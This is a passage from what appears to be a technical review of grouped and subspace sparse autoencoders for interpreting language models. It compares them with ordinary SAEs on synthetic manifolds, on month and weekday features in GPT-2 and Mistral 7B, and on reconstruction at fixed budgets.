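The number of groups stays close to the minimum in every row. With 64 active scalars, SASA explained slightly more variance than the SAE for features of four or more dimensions and slightly less for one-dimensional ones. With 32 active scalars, it kept 83.0% of the variance of 16-dimensional features, against 47.1% for the SAE, but it did worse on 12-dimensional features (84.1% against 94.3%) and one-dimensional ones (91.6% against 99.6%). A 12-dimensional feature needs two groups of width 8, but the gate opens only four groups for four features, so wide features leave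 too few groups for the others.

The contrast between 2.1 groups and 646.8 latents overstates the difference, because Dalili and Mahdavi counted the two differently. They counted SAE latents by how much they contributed, but for SASA they counted groups whose directions together span 90% of the feature's subspace, regardless of what else those groups contain. At width 16, the dictionary also had exactly 256 groups for 256 features.

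### The Manifold Zoo

Jerpelea and Ananthram call their synthetic data the Manifold Zoo. It is built in nearly the same way as the data of Fel and colleagues, with four features per vector. In one version the features occur independently, and in the other some tend to occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained only the Grassmannian design, with four groups of width three active on each vector.

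For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters and 12 active latents. They also tried two methods that group the SAE's latents after training, based on when they fire.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
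| Grassmannian groups | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The score of 0.36 may reflect the limits of single latents more than what the SAE learned. If the segments are centred on zero, as they are in the data of Fel and colleagues, a latent with a nonnegative coefficient covers half of a segment and can score at most 0.5. Such a latent can score at most 0.25 on a circle and about 0.17 on a sphere. Averaged over the 128 features, the maximum would be roughly 0.35.

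The fairer comparison is therefore with the grouped latents, which score 0.65 against 0.77 for the subspace latents. The gap widens when features are correlated, because the grouping methods can merge two features that often occur together. Features in text often do, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide.

The Grassmannian design scored at least 0.93 in the tests of Fel and colleagues but 0.77 on the Manifold Zoo. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't explain the difference. Some of it may be because Fel and colleagues chose the best of many configurations, while the Manifold Zoo score comes from one fixed setting.

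### One feature in two groups

To see which features the groups missed, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the same autoencoder ten times from different random starting points. A single group almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus. The other shapes, including circles, were recovered well in some runs and poorly in others. For each feature, they counted how many groups it took to pass an $R^2$ of 0.8. The count was one, two or more than eight, and they treated more than eight as a failure. Every feature had a group to itself in at least one of the ten runs, so the design can capture every shape tested.

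When two groups share a feature, they divide it by axes. Jerpelea and Ananthram plotted a Swiss roll and a helix, and for each shape, each group's contributions formed a flattened version that became the full shape when the two were added. An ordinary SAE divides a feature by region, so a latent that covers part of the weekday circle still picks out particular days. If two groups each held one axis of that circle, neither group would pick out particular days. Wednesday and Saturday have the same first coordinate in the worked example, so a person reading only the group for that axis couldn't tell them apart.

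Such a split also makes reconstruction worse. Suppose a vector contains four features of length 1, and one of them has two thirds of its squared length in one group and one third in another. The gate keeps only four of the five groups, so it drops the weakest and loses a third of that feature's squared length, which a single group would have kept. The split persists because the two groups diverge during training until each covers what the other misses. By the end, they fire together more than chance would predict, but not often.

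Jerpelea and Ananthram first suspected that the settings were causing features to split. They tried 128, 256 and 512 groups, and features split in every case. With 128 groups for 128 features, each split leaves some other feature without a group of its own. They also raised the number of active groups from four to six and eight, and recovery got worse. At eight, no feature had a group to itself. The gate can then select two groups for every feature in the vector, so splitting a feature probably no longer carries a penalty.

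Changing the gate worked better. Two existing methods for ordinary SAEs discourage latents from sharing directions. One uses matching pursuit, but Jerpelea and Ananthram point out that this can cause a new kind of feature composition. The other penalises similarity between every pair of latents, which they found took a lot of compute and was too strict early in training.

Tournament Top-K instead stops two groups from firing on the same vector if their subspaces overlap. Split groups end up nearly perpendicular, so its lower threshold of 0.1 detects a true split only about a third of the time. That seems to be enough, because each exclusion makes the two groups more alike, which makes the split easier to detect.

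On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. The mean $R^2$, a separate measure that also starts at 0.77 in the table, rose too. About one manifold in ten was still not recovered well, even though every feature in this data fits inside a group.

### From planted data to a language model

Bhalla and colleagues found compact capture on planted manifolds but dilution on Llama 3.1 8B, so the synthetic result did not carry over to that model. They use the sum of manifolds as a setting for proofs and don't claim that real networks follow it.

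Real activations differ from the planted ones in ways that matter for groups. In the toy data of Fel and colleagues, every feature is equally common and has the same average size, so experiments on it can't test whether splitting a common feature crowds out rare ones. In text, some features are thousands of times more common than others. The planted features fill their shapes evenly, whereas weekdays form seven clusters.

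The number of active groups is also harder to set correctly on real activations. The Manifold Zoo results got worse as soon as there were more active groups than features present, and on real activations the number of features present is unknown and varies from token to token. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained groups of width three on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, with 64 groups active at a time. Most features were spread over several groups, and the researchers had to remove quite a few groups at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features. They did not test any language models.

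Planted data also can't show that a language model contains multidimensional features for the groups to find. According to *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a basic difficulty in judging success is that related latents in a group trained on GPT-2 might form one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. The researchers' only ground truth was a handful of known features, such as the circles of weekdays and months.

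## Do weekdays, months and numbers come out as single latents?

The calendar circles are the nearest thing to planted features in a real language model, because Engels and colleagues had already found them with ordinary SAEs. A good subspace autoencoder should find each of them again in one group. For the months, that requires four things:

1. One group is active on every month name and seldom on other words.
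2. No other group supplies much of the months' representation.
3. The months lie in calendar order inside the group.
4. Changing the group's contribution changes the model's output, and moving from one month's position to another's changes which month the model predicts.

A plot of a circle is evidence only for the third condition. An ordinary SAE can produce the same plot from dozens of latents, because the plot shows the sum of their contributions.

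### Months in the 2024 group SAEs

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a direct test of width-two groups trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Engels took sentences from the Pile that end in a month name, picked the top 25 latents active on them, and rebuilt the activations from those 25 alone. The months formed a circle in the third and fourth principal components, but an ordinary SAE also produced a circle.

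Both autoencoders needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes. The grouped autoencoder used 25 for the months, and about half of them shared a group with another of the 25, which Engels found promising. Each group has two latents, so the months were spread over nearly 20 groups, about six of which had both latents among the 25. Two of the 25 would almost never share a group by chance, so the grouping did bring together latents that respond to months, but no group came close to representing the whole year.

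The ordinary SAE's latents mostly fired on one month each and pointed straight at that month's cluster, while many of the grouped SAE's latents fired on several neighbouring months. Engels thought the groups might be learning the plane itself. Another possible reason is the ban on negative coefficients, which limits a group with perpendicular directions to three or four neighbouring months.

Engels reports no intervention on the groups, so the fourth condition went untested.

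### The month ring in Mistral 7B

SASA allows signed coefficients, and its groups for Mistral 7B have eight dimensions, so one group could hold the whole ring. To check, Dalili and Mahdavi first listed the units that respond to months, which they defined as those active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name in the Pile and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. They found 8 such groups in SASA, compared with 77 such latents in the ordinary SAE that Engels and colleagues had published for the same layer.

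They then recorded which unit's contribution reached furthest in the direction of each point on the ring. Across the whole ring, that unit was always one of twelve latents for the SAE and one of two groups for SASA. On month names, the two groups account for 67% of the activity of the eight qualifying groups, and the twelve latents account for 28% of the activity of the 77 qualifying latents. In the more dominant of the two groups, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

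The order condition therefore holds, at least for averages. The condition that no other group carries much of the feature holds only in part, since two groups share two thirds of the activity and the other six have the remaining third. If all units were equally active, two of the eight groups would have 25% of the activity and 12 of the 77 latents would have 16%. The activity is still more concentrated in SASA, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference. The published SAE also keeps about 285 latents active on a token, while SASA keeps about 10 groups, which leaves the SAE far more room for weak month latents. These shares also exclude any group that supplies part of every month but is active on more than 1% of other tokens.

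Dalili and Mahdavi also measured overlap between groups in a GPT-2 dictionary of 2,048 groups. Among the 500 most active groups, only 0.16% of pairs (about 200) had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. However, low overlap doesn't rule out a feature being divided between groups, because in the synthetic tests of Jerpelea and Ananthram, the two groups that shared a feature ended up nearly perpendicular.

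### One GPT-2 group for the whole calendar

In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi searched for a group that responds to temporal words in general. They put weekdays, months, seasons, years and other time words into sentence templates such as "The meeting is on" and "The festival is in", and ranked the groups by how well their norms separated these words from background tokens. They selected group 1473, which is active on days, months, years and seasons in ordinary web text. A PCA of its six coefficients puts these four categories in separate regions. The five passages on which the group is most active are all news sentences that name a weekday.

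Group 1473 fires on every member, but it merges features that Engels and colleagues found in separate clusters of GPT-2 latents. A token is hardly ever both a weekday and a month, so the group is probably reducible in their sense, with several features using the same six dimensions on different tokens. Its norm indicates only that the token refers to time.

Dalili and Mahdavi show a circle of months inside this group too, but that plot is weak evidence of calendar order. They averaged the group's coefficients for each month and fitted a linear map that sends the twelve averages as close as possible to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve points, the best map would explain about 55% of the variance of the target points even if the averages were random. The seasons in the plot are not independent evidence, because each is the average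 of its months and doesn't use the group's response to words like "winter".

### Ten families of words

Dalili and Mahdavi tested GPT-2 more systematically on ten families of words, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They compared SASA with the three ordinary SAEs they had trained to match it: a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. A BatchTopK SAE limits the total number of active latents across a batch. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activation.

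The first test measures family absorption. For each family, a linear probe finds the direction in activation space that best separates the family's words from other tokens. An activation's length along this direction indicates how strongly it marks, for example, "weekday". A selection procedure then chooses the family's main units, adding another only if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. On some tokens, the main units supply less than the activation's full length along the probe direction. Up to three other units then count as absorbing the feature if they point at least slightly in the probe direction and together supply at least 40% of the full length. For example, if a weekday token's activation has length 10 along the probe direction, and the main unit supplies 4 and another unit supplies 5, the other unit has absorbed part of the feature.

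With 24,576 directions and 120 active scalars, mean absorption was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best of the three SAEs. Full absorption, in which every main unit is inactive and another unit represents the family, was 10.9% and 25.0%, respectively. The table gives mean absorption for SASA and the best SAE in each of the other settings.

| Directions | Design | 60 active scalars | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
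| 12,288 | SASA | 5.5% | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| 12,288 | best SAE | 43.4% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| 24,576 | SASA | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| 24,576 | best SAE | 32.0% | 46.4% | 54.3% |
| 49,152 | SASA | 13.7% | 31.5% | 58.1% |
| 49,152 | best SAE | 29.1% | 49.6% | 58.6% |

SASA's advantage is large when few groups are active and disappears when 40 groups are active in the largest dictionary. A family can have a low absorption score even if it is split across several groups. For example, if two groups divide the months between them and the procedure selects both as main units, nothing counts as absorbed. The probe direction also marks only membership in the family, so the score doesn't depend on whether the group represents Monday and Thursday differently.

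Dalili and Mahdavi publish only averages over the ten families, not the scores for weekdays, months or numbers. A single family can change such an average substantially. SASA's full absorption at 24,576 directions is 0.8% with 60 active scalars, 10.9% with 120 and 0.8% with 240. One family whose main group failed on nearly every token would be enough to produce the 10.9%.

The second test asks whether a unit that detects a family also encodes the member. Dalili and Mahdavi ranked units by how well their activity picks out the family, then trained a linear classifier to name the member from the coefficients of the best ones. For SASA they used one group of width six, and for the SAEs up to six latents. In the main comparison, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with a SASA group and 68.9% with latents from the best SAE. With up to four groups or 24 latents, the figures rose to 94.8%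 and 86.7%. The smaller dictionary, with 12,288 directions, has results for more budgets:

| Active scalars | SASA, one group | Best SAE, up to 6 latents | SASA, up to 4 groups | Best SAE, up to 24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69.2% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 52.7% |
| 60 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 87.0% | 76.9% |
| 120 | 78.2% | 66.1% | 95.7% | 84.5% |
| 240 | 68.0% | 65.8% | 87.6% | 81.3% |

The selection rule puts ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage because a unit qualifies only if it is active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE shatters the weekday feature into one latent per day, each latent is active on about a seventh of the weekday examples, so none qualifies, although six of them would identify all seven days perfectly. At 30 active scalars, raising the limit from 6 latents to 24 left all three SAEs' scores unchanged to one decimal place, which suggests that at most six latents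 per family qualified. The test fairly measures whether the unit that detects a family also identifies its members, but not whether an SAE has that information somewhere in its code.

At 30 active scalars, raising the limit from one group to four also barely improves SASA's accuracy, so most families probably had a single qualifying group. With more active scalars, the extra groups help a lot, so some of the information that identifies a member must lie outside the best group or be easier to read when the other groups are included. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure order, since it can separate the seven weekdays equally well if they are scattered at random through the group's six dimensions, as long as they are far enough apart.

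### Steering months and weekdays

For the fourth condition, Dalili and Mahdavi returned to Mistral 7B and intervened at layer 8. For months and weekdays separately, they picked the group whose norm best distinguished the names from other tokens. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen name has a larger norm than a randomly chosen other token. They counted "May" and "March" as months only in date contexts.

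The prompts state a fact and then begin to repeat it, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The model almost always continues with a weekday. Dalili and Mahdavi changed the activation at the first "Monday" and measured the total probability the model gave to the seven weekday names as the next token, or to the twelve month names in the month prompts.

In the removal test, they projected the group's eight-dimensional subspace out of the activation:

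| What they removed | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| the selected group's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| the subspace of the next-best group for the same names | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| the subspace of the other calendar group | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| a random subspace of eight dimensions | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| a random vector as long as the component removed | 86.2% | 89.7% |

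The controls show that the drop is not due to the size of the change, and that months don't depend on the weekday group or weekdays on the month group. Removing the next-best group has a tiny effect, which is the best evidence that one group carries most of the information that identifies a month.

The group doesn't carry all the information about the name. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp", the model gave month names a probability of 5.6% and weekday names 5.0%. Removing the group takes the model a little over half of the way to these figures, which are for prompts that never mention a month or weekday. Other groups may hold the rest of the information, and some of it may have reached later tokens in the layers before the intervention.

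The addition test starts from the prompts with the unrelated noun and adds a vector to the noun's activation. The vector is the group's average contribution over month names or weekday names in four other templates. Adding it once raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 34.6%, and adding it at double strength raised it to 78.7%. Weekday names reached 52.0% and 80.1%. At up to double strength, vectors of the same length from the control groups or in random directions never raised month names above 8.3% or weekday names above 12.0%. At four times the strength, the next-best group's vector reached about 15% for both. The effect mostly persists when the context changes, as the month vector raised month names to 56.8% in sentences written for weekdays.

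Both tests add up the probabilities of all the names, so they measure whether the concept is present, not which name it is. In the addition test, averaging also removes the position. If the months were evenly spaced on a ring around the origin, their average would be zero and adding it would do nothing. The strong effect means that the group's month positions share a large common component, which a standard latent could represent with one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around the ring in the original activations, without using a group. They did not test whether moving a group's coefficients from March to June makes the model say "June".

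### Numbers, years and ages

There is much less evidence for numeric features. Numbers are only one of the ten word families averaged above, and the family has at most 16 members. The classifier also treats these members as unrelated labels, so mistaking 7 for 8 counts the same as mistaking 7 for 70. Even perfect accuracy would therefore not show that a group arranges numbers by size.

Years appear only in Group 1473. They have their own region in the group's PCA plot, but the plot colours points by category, so it doesn't show whether 1996 lies next to 1997. The group's six dimensions may also be too few to represent years alongside days, months and seasons. Bhalla and colleagues found separate latents for last digit and decade in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that years vary in at least two ways.

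Dalili and Mahdavi found a curve for age in Mistral 7B's layer 8 activations, and moving along it made the model favour "senior" over "child". They don't report a group that contains the curve.

Numbers may also lie on a helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) lists this finding beside the weekday circle. The simplest helix needs three dimensions, two for the circular part and one for the linear part, so a group of width six or eight could represent one. Neither Dalili and Mahdavi nor Engels and his collaborators looked for a helix in their groups. One test would be to find the group most active on the numbers from 0 to 99, check whether its coefficients trace a helix, and then see whether changing them from their values for 3 to their values for 5 changes the model's answer to a sum.

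### A circle can come from word statistics

All of these tests assume that the circle is the feature a group ought to capture. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained an autoencoder on a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of a Wikipedia text collection, with no word order and no dates to calculate with. The autoencoder had to compress each record into 1,000 numbers, and it learned a direction for every word. The twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order.

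The circle of months was already in the data. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and PCA on the twelve month entries alone also produces a ring. The autoencoder used these correlations to let related words contribute to each other's reconstruction, as "December" does for "Christmas". Seasonal words therefore lie near the months they occur with, as "winter" does in Mistral 7B.

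The true features here are known to be twelve separate words. A passage can mention March and October together, which a single point on a ring cannot represent. A calendar circle in a PCA plot can therefore come from twelve one-dimensional features whose directions are arranged in a ring. This argument is weaker for a language model's activation on a month token, which usually has only one month to represent, but it still makes a circle weaker evidence for a feature that needs a group.

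### Seven points or a ring

Gupta and colleagues asked whether points between the weekdays represent anything in the model. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated some tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day over many sentences and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. If the ring is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something intermediate.

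When Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's activation around the curve at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28, near the output, changed the output smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues had found this smooth behaviour at layer 28, and it seemed to support a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that activations a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the pattern suggests seven separate states.

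The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 6.68 times and GPT-2 XL 1.34 times. When Gupta and colleagues counted changes in all directions, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The evidence for spokes is therefore strongest in Mistral and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. Part of the effect also comes from the output scores of the weekday names, though some of it remained after they excluded those scores.

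Gupta and colleagues also tested whether time of day might fill the gaps between weekdays, since Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early and late times shift a weekday towards its neighbours. In sentences like "It was 9am on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Inside the plane, clock times turned a weekday by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by more than an hour.

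The gaps between spokes also stay empty when a prompt expresses uncertainty between two days. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely, but stayed on the spoke of one of them. At an even split it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The pattern held for five other phrasings of the uncertainty, although neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

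If this is right, seven ordinary latents, one per day, describe the weekdays rather well, and a less certain day would simply have a smaller coefficient. The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues would fit too. A group with free coordinates can still represent the seven points in order, and has the advantage of treating weekdays as one family. But the model would never use most of the positions the group allows, and changing a coefficient smoothly to go from Monday to Tuesday would not produce a meaningful series of states.

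The result concerns one feature, and weekdays are more likely than most to look discrete because the concept itself is discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous features such as colour to later work. They also acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why regions of low sensitivity arise, or whether they reliably mark the activations a model normally produces. The ring still matters despite the discrete steps. On prompts that ask for a day some number of days after another, moving the weekday token to a different day's position on the ring gave the matching answer about 70% of the time in layers up to 14, and the effect vanished by layer 22.

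### Context and further dimensions

In web text, the words before a weekday also shift the whole ring, without rotating it. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and read the activations at layer 28 of Llama. Activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clean clusters appeared.

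Context makes it harder to read a position from a group, because a group that spans the weekday plane also picks up whatever part of the context's shift lies in that plane, unless the encoder learns to cancel it or other groups account for it. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared units on the Mistral month ring, they avoided this problem by first subtracting each sentence's average. Their ring shows that the months have an order once the context is removed, but reading the month from a single token in running text is harder.

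The circle's plane is also only part of how these models represent calendar words. In the month test on GPT-2, two other principal components explained more variance than the two that contained the circle. In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time sentences, the weekday plane explained 25% of the variance at the weekday token, and the first component, which mostly tracked the hour, explained another 19.5%. When Dalili and Mahdavi ran PCA on GPT-2's activations for prompts with temporal words, they needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance.

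Some of this is context that belongs in other groups, but some may belong to the days. Seven points can span six dimensions, and a circle shows only the two with the most variation. Twelve months can span eleven, more than the eight that a SASA group has in Mistral 7B. If the months use more than eight, no single group could represent them completely, which may be one reason two groups dominate the month ring there.

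## What happens to reconstruction at a fixed budget?

Groups reconstruct GPT-2's activations worse than ordinary latents when both have the same number of active coefficients, but often better when both have the same number of active units, counting each group as one. The main GPT-2 run of Dalili and Mahdavi has four budgets that a comparison could hold equal: 120 active coefficients, 20 active groups, 24,576 decoder columns and about 179 bits to identify the active groups. An ordinary SAE can match some of these at once, but not all four.

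### Two measures of the loss

Explained variance applies the $R^2$ of the synthetic tests to whole activations. The CE score measures the effect on the language model instead. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and record the cross-entropy $L$, the average negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next:

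$$\text{CE score} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the loss with the reconstructions, $L_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activations.

Replacing the activations with zeros ruins the model's predictions, so usable autoencoders score close to 100% and small differences matter. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.5 and rises to 10.5 with zeros. One percentage point of CE score then corresponds to a loss difference of 0.07. A score of 98.7% means a loss 0.09 higher than normal, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 9% on average. A score of 99.6% lowers that probability by about 3%.

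The two measures can give different results because squared error counts every direction in the activation equally, while the model's later layers depend on some directions more than others.

### Equal active scalars

With a budget of 120 active directions, the best code from an ordinary SAE is never worse than the best grouped code, provided both autoencoders contain the same 24,576 directions and allow signed coefficients. The SAE could choose the 120 directions in any 20 six-dimensional groups, but very few sets of 120 directions form 20 complete groups. If a token contains 20 six-dimensional features, each with its own group, both autoencoders can reconstruct it perfectly. If it contains 120 unrelated one-dimensional features in 120 different groups, the SAE can use all of them, while the grouped autoencoder can use only 20.

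A trained encoder doesn't always find the best code, and in the synthetic tests SASA reconstructed wide features better than a TopK SAE with the same number of active scalars. On GPT-2, SASA did worse than the other SAEs. With 24,576 columns and 120 active scalars, Dalili and Mahdavi report a CE score of 98.7% for SASA, 99.6% for the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and 99.7% for the BatchTopK SAE. SASA's loss of 1.3 points was three to four times as large as the others'.

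They also varied the group width and the number of active scalars in a dictionary with 12,288 columns. The table gives CE scores, with the number of active units in brackets. The other two SAEs were always within 0.1 points of the TopK SAE.

| Autoencoder | 30 active scalars | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 98.7% (30) | 99.2% (60) | 99.5% (120) | 99.8% (240) |
| SASA, width 2 | 96.8% (15) | 98.2% (30) | 99.0% (60) | 99.6% (120) |
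| SASA, width 4 | – | 97.6% (15) | 98.8% (30) | 99.4% (60) |
| SASA, width 6 | 95.8% (5) | 97.3% (10) | 98.5% (20) | 99.3% (40) |
| SASA, width 8 | – | – | 98.4% (15) | 99.3% (30) |

At width six, SASA loses three to four times as much as the ordinary SAEs in every column. SASA needs 240 active scalars to reach 99.3%, while ordinary SAEs reach 99.2% to 99.3% with 60, a quarter as many.

Ordinary SAEs with 30 active scalars reconstruct slightly better than SASA with 120. The best of them, the Matryoshka SAE, has a mean family absorption of 26.5%, against 25.5% for SASA. SASA has a large advantage in absorption when both designs have the same number of active scalars, but most of that advantage disappears when they reconstruct about equally well.

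Within SASA, narrower groups reconstruct at least as well as wider ones in every column, as the argument about freedom predicts. With 120 active scalars, the loss is 0.5 points for single latents, 1.0 for pairs, 1.2 for groups of four and 1.5 for groups of six. The largest increase is from single latents to pairs, which halves the number of independent choices and adds 0.5 points. Going from pairs to groups of four halves it again but adds only 0.2, so something other than group width probably contributes to the gap between SASA and the ordinary SAEs.

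### Comparisons with ReLU SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi report explained variance for SASA on real activations only in a comparison with published ReLU SAEs, where the budgets are unequal.

| Model | Autoencoder | Columns | Active scalars | Explained variance | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU SAE | 24,576 | 60 | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 | SASA | 12,288 | 60 | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Mistral 7B | ReLU SAE | 65,536 | 285 | 96.7% | 94.1% |
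| Mistral 7B | SASA | 32,768 | 80 | 98.6% | 95.1% |

On Mistral, SASA beats the baseline on both measures with half the columns and fewer than a third of the active scalars. This is its best reconstruction result, but it is little evidence that grouping helps, because the baseline is weak. On GPT-2, a TopK SAE with 60 active scalars scores 99.2%, while the ReLU SAE loses two and a half times as much despite having twice as many columns. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't train a TopK SAE on Mistral, so a large part of SASA's gain there could come from selecting units by rank, which avoids the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty.

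In the Mistral rows, SASA reduces the unexplained variance by more than half, from 3.3% to 1.4%, but reduces the loss in CE score by only a sixth.

The group SAEs that Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann trained in 2024 had the same kind of baseline. They explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE and also had a better CE score, but *Negative Results on Group SAEs* notes that ReLU SAEs are far from the state of the art. The gated and TopK versions showed no such gain.

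Shrinkage could explain both results. The L1 penalty lowers every active coefficient by $\theta$, while the group penalty lowers two equal coefficients in a group by only $0.71\,\theta$ each. Groups can therefore reconstruct slightly better even if their two latents are unrelated. TopK doesn't shrink coefficients, so the advantage of grouping should vanish there, as it did.

### Equal active groups

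Comparing dictionaries at an equal number of active groups favours wide groups, so Fel and colleagues couldn't choose a width by reconstruction quality. They trained 96 configurations of each of their three designs on the last layer of DINOv3, with widths from 1 to 32, dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 groups, and 8 to 64 active groups. Explained variance on held-out images rose with width, dictionary size and the number of active groups. The advantage of groups over single directions was largest in small dictionaries and shrank as the dictionary grew.

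The GPT-2 runs show the same pattern within SASA. With 30 active groups, the CE score is 98.2% at width two, 98.8% at width four and 99.3% at width eight. But a TopK SAE with 30 active latents scores 98.7%, which is higher than SASA with 30 active pairs. The TopK SAE also scores higher with 60 active latents than SASA does with 60 active pairs, 99.2% to 99.0%, and scores lower only when the number is 120.

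This is odd, because any 30 latents fit inside 30 pairs. If we arranged the TopK SAE's directions in pairs, a grouped code could copy any of the SAE's codes by setting unused partners to zero, so the best grouped code would have at most the same squared error. The shortfall must therefore come from how SASA finds its codes or how training went, not from the restriction to groups.

One likely cause is the absence of any threshold inside a group. Suppose a pair holds two unrelated features and only the first is present. The encoder still gives the second a small coefficient, say 0.3, because other features on the token overlap with its direction. A TopK SAE would drop the 0.3 because it ranks too low. In SASA, the first coefficient causes the whole group to be selected, so the 0.3 is kept and the reconstruction includes some of a feature that isn't there. With a linear encoder, training can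 reduce such errors but can't remove them. The penalty on dimensions and the differences in training set-up may also contribute, but Dalili and Mahdavi didn't test these causes separately on GPT-2.

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues shows a clearer gain over a stronger baseline. They trained it on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The baseline TopK SAEs, trained on the same data, matched the reconstruction error of the published Gemma Scope SAEs. The hierarchical SAE had a higher CE score and explained more variance than the baseline at every dictionary size, with either 16 or 64 sublatents per parent. With 64 sublatents, it did about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation.

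Both designs kept 32 top-level latents active, but each active parent in the hierarchical SAE also adds one sublatent, so the hierarchical SAE has up to 64 active scalars. It also has more parameters. An ordinary latent needs one encoder vector and one decoder vector. A parent with a four-dimensional subspace needs eight more vectors to project into the subspace and back, which makes it about five times as large. A parent with an eight-dimensional subspace is about nine times as large. The natural comparison at equal active scalars would be a TopK SAE with 64 active latents, which the paper doesn't report.

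SMixAE can't be compared with these designs. Fel and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, and their score of 0.71 measures how well single experts match planted features, not how well the whole autoencoder reconstructs an activation.

### Equal decoder columns

The comparison between SASA and the three ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 also holds the number of columns equal, but this matters much less than the number of active scalars. With 120 active scalars, going from 12,288 to 24,576 columns raised SASA's CE score from 98.5% to 98.7% and the TopK SAE's from 99.5% to 99.6%. Doubling the active scalars in the smaller dictionary instead raised the scores to 99.3% and 99.8%, respectively.

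More columns help because the gate has more to choose from. Dalili and Mahdavi show the value of choice in an experiment without an autoencoder. They sorted 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters, fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each cluster, and reconstructed each new activation from up to 16 of these subspaces. This explained 84.0% of the variance, against 74.5% for the top 256 principal components of the whole data set. Both methods use at most 256 coefficients per activation, but the subspaces offer 4,096 directions to choose from, while the principal components are the same 256 directions for every activation.

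With the same number of columns, one dictionary has 4,096 groups and the other has 24,576 latents. If each group represents a whole feature, the grouped dictionary leaves fewer units to inspect, which is an advantage. But if most features in GPT-2 need only one direction, it has room for far fewer of them, unless several share a group.

### Equal bits

Counting bits lets us compare the different budgets. Specifying which $s$ of $K$ groups are active takes $\log_2\binom{K}{s}$ bits, which gives 179 bits for SASA and 1,089 for an ordinary SAE. Both also need 120 coefficients, so SASA uses about 910 fewer bits per token, or 7.6 fewer per coefficient. With only 179 bits to identify its active latents, an ordinary SAE of the same size could have about 15 of them.

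The hierarchical SAE also takes fewer bits to identify its active latents. With 16,384 parents, 32 of them active, and 16 sublatents each, identifying the active parents takes about 330 bits and identifying one active sublatent in each takes 4 more per parent, for a total of about 458. An ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents would need about 600 bits to identify 64 active ones.

A cheaper code is only better if it leaves no more error to correct. The description length that Fel and colleagues used to choose a width accounts for this. With an allowed error $\delta$ per coordinate, it is

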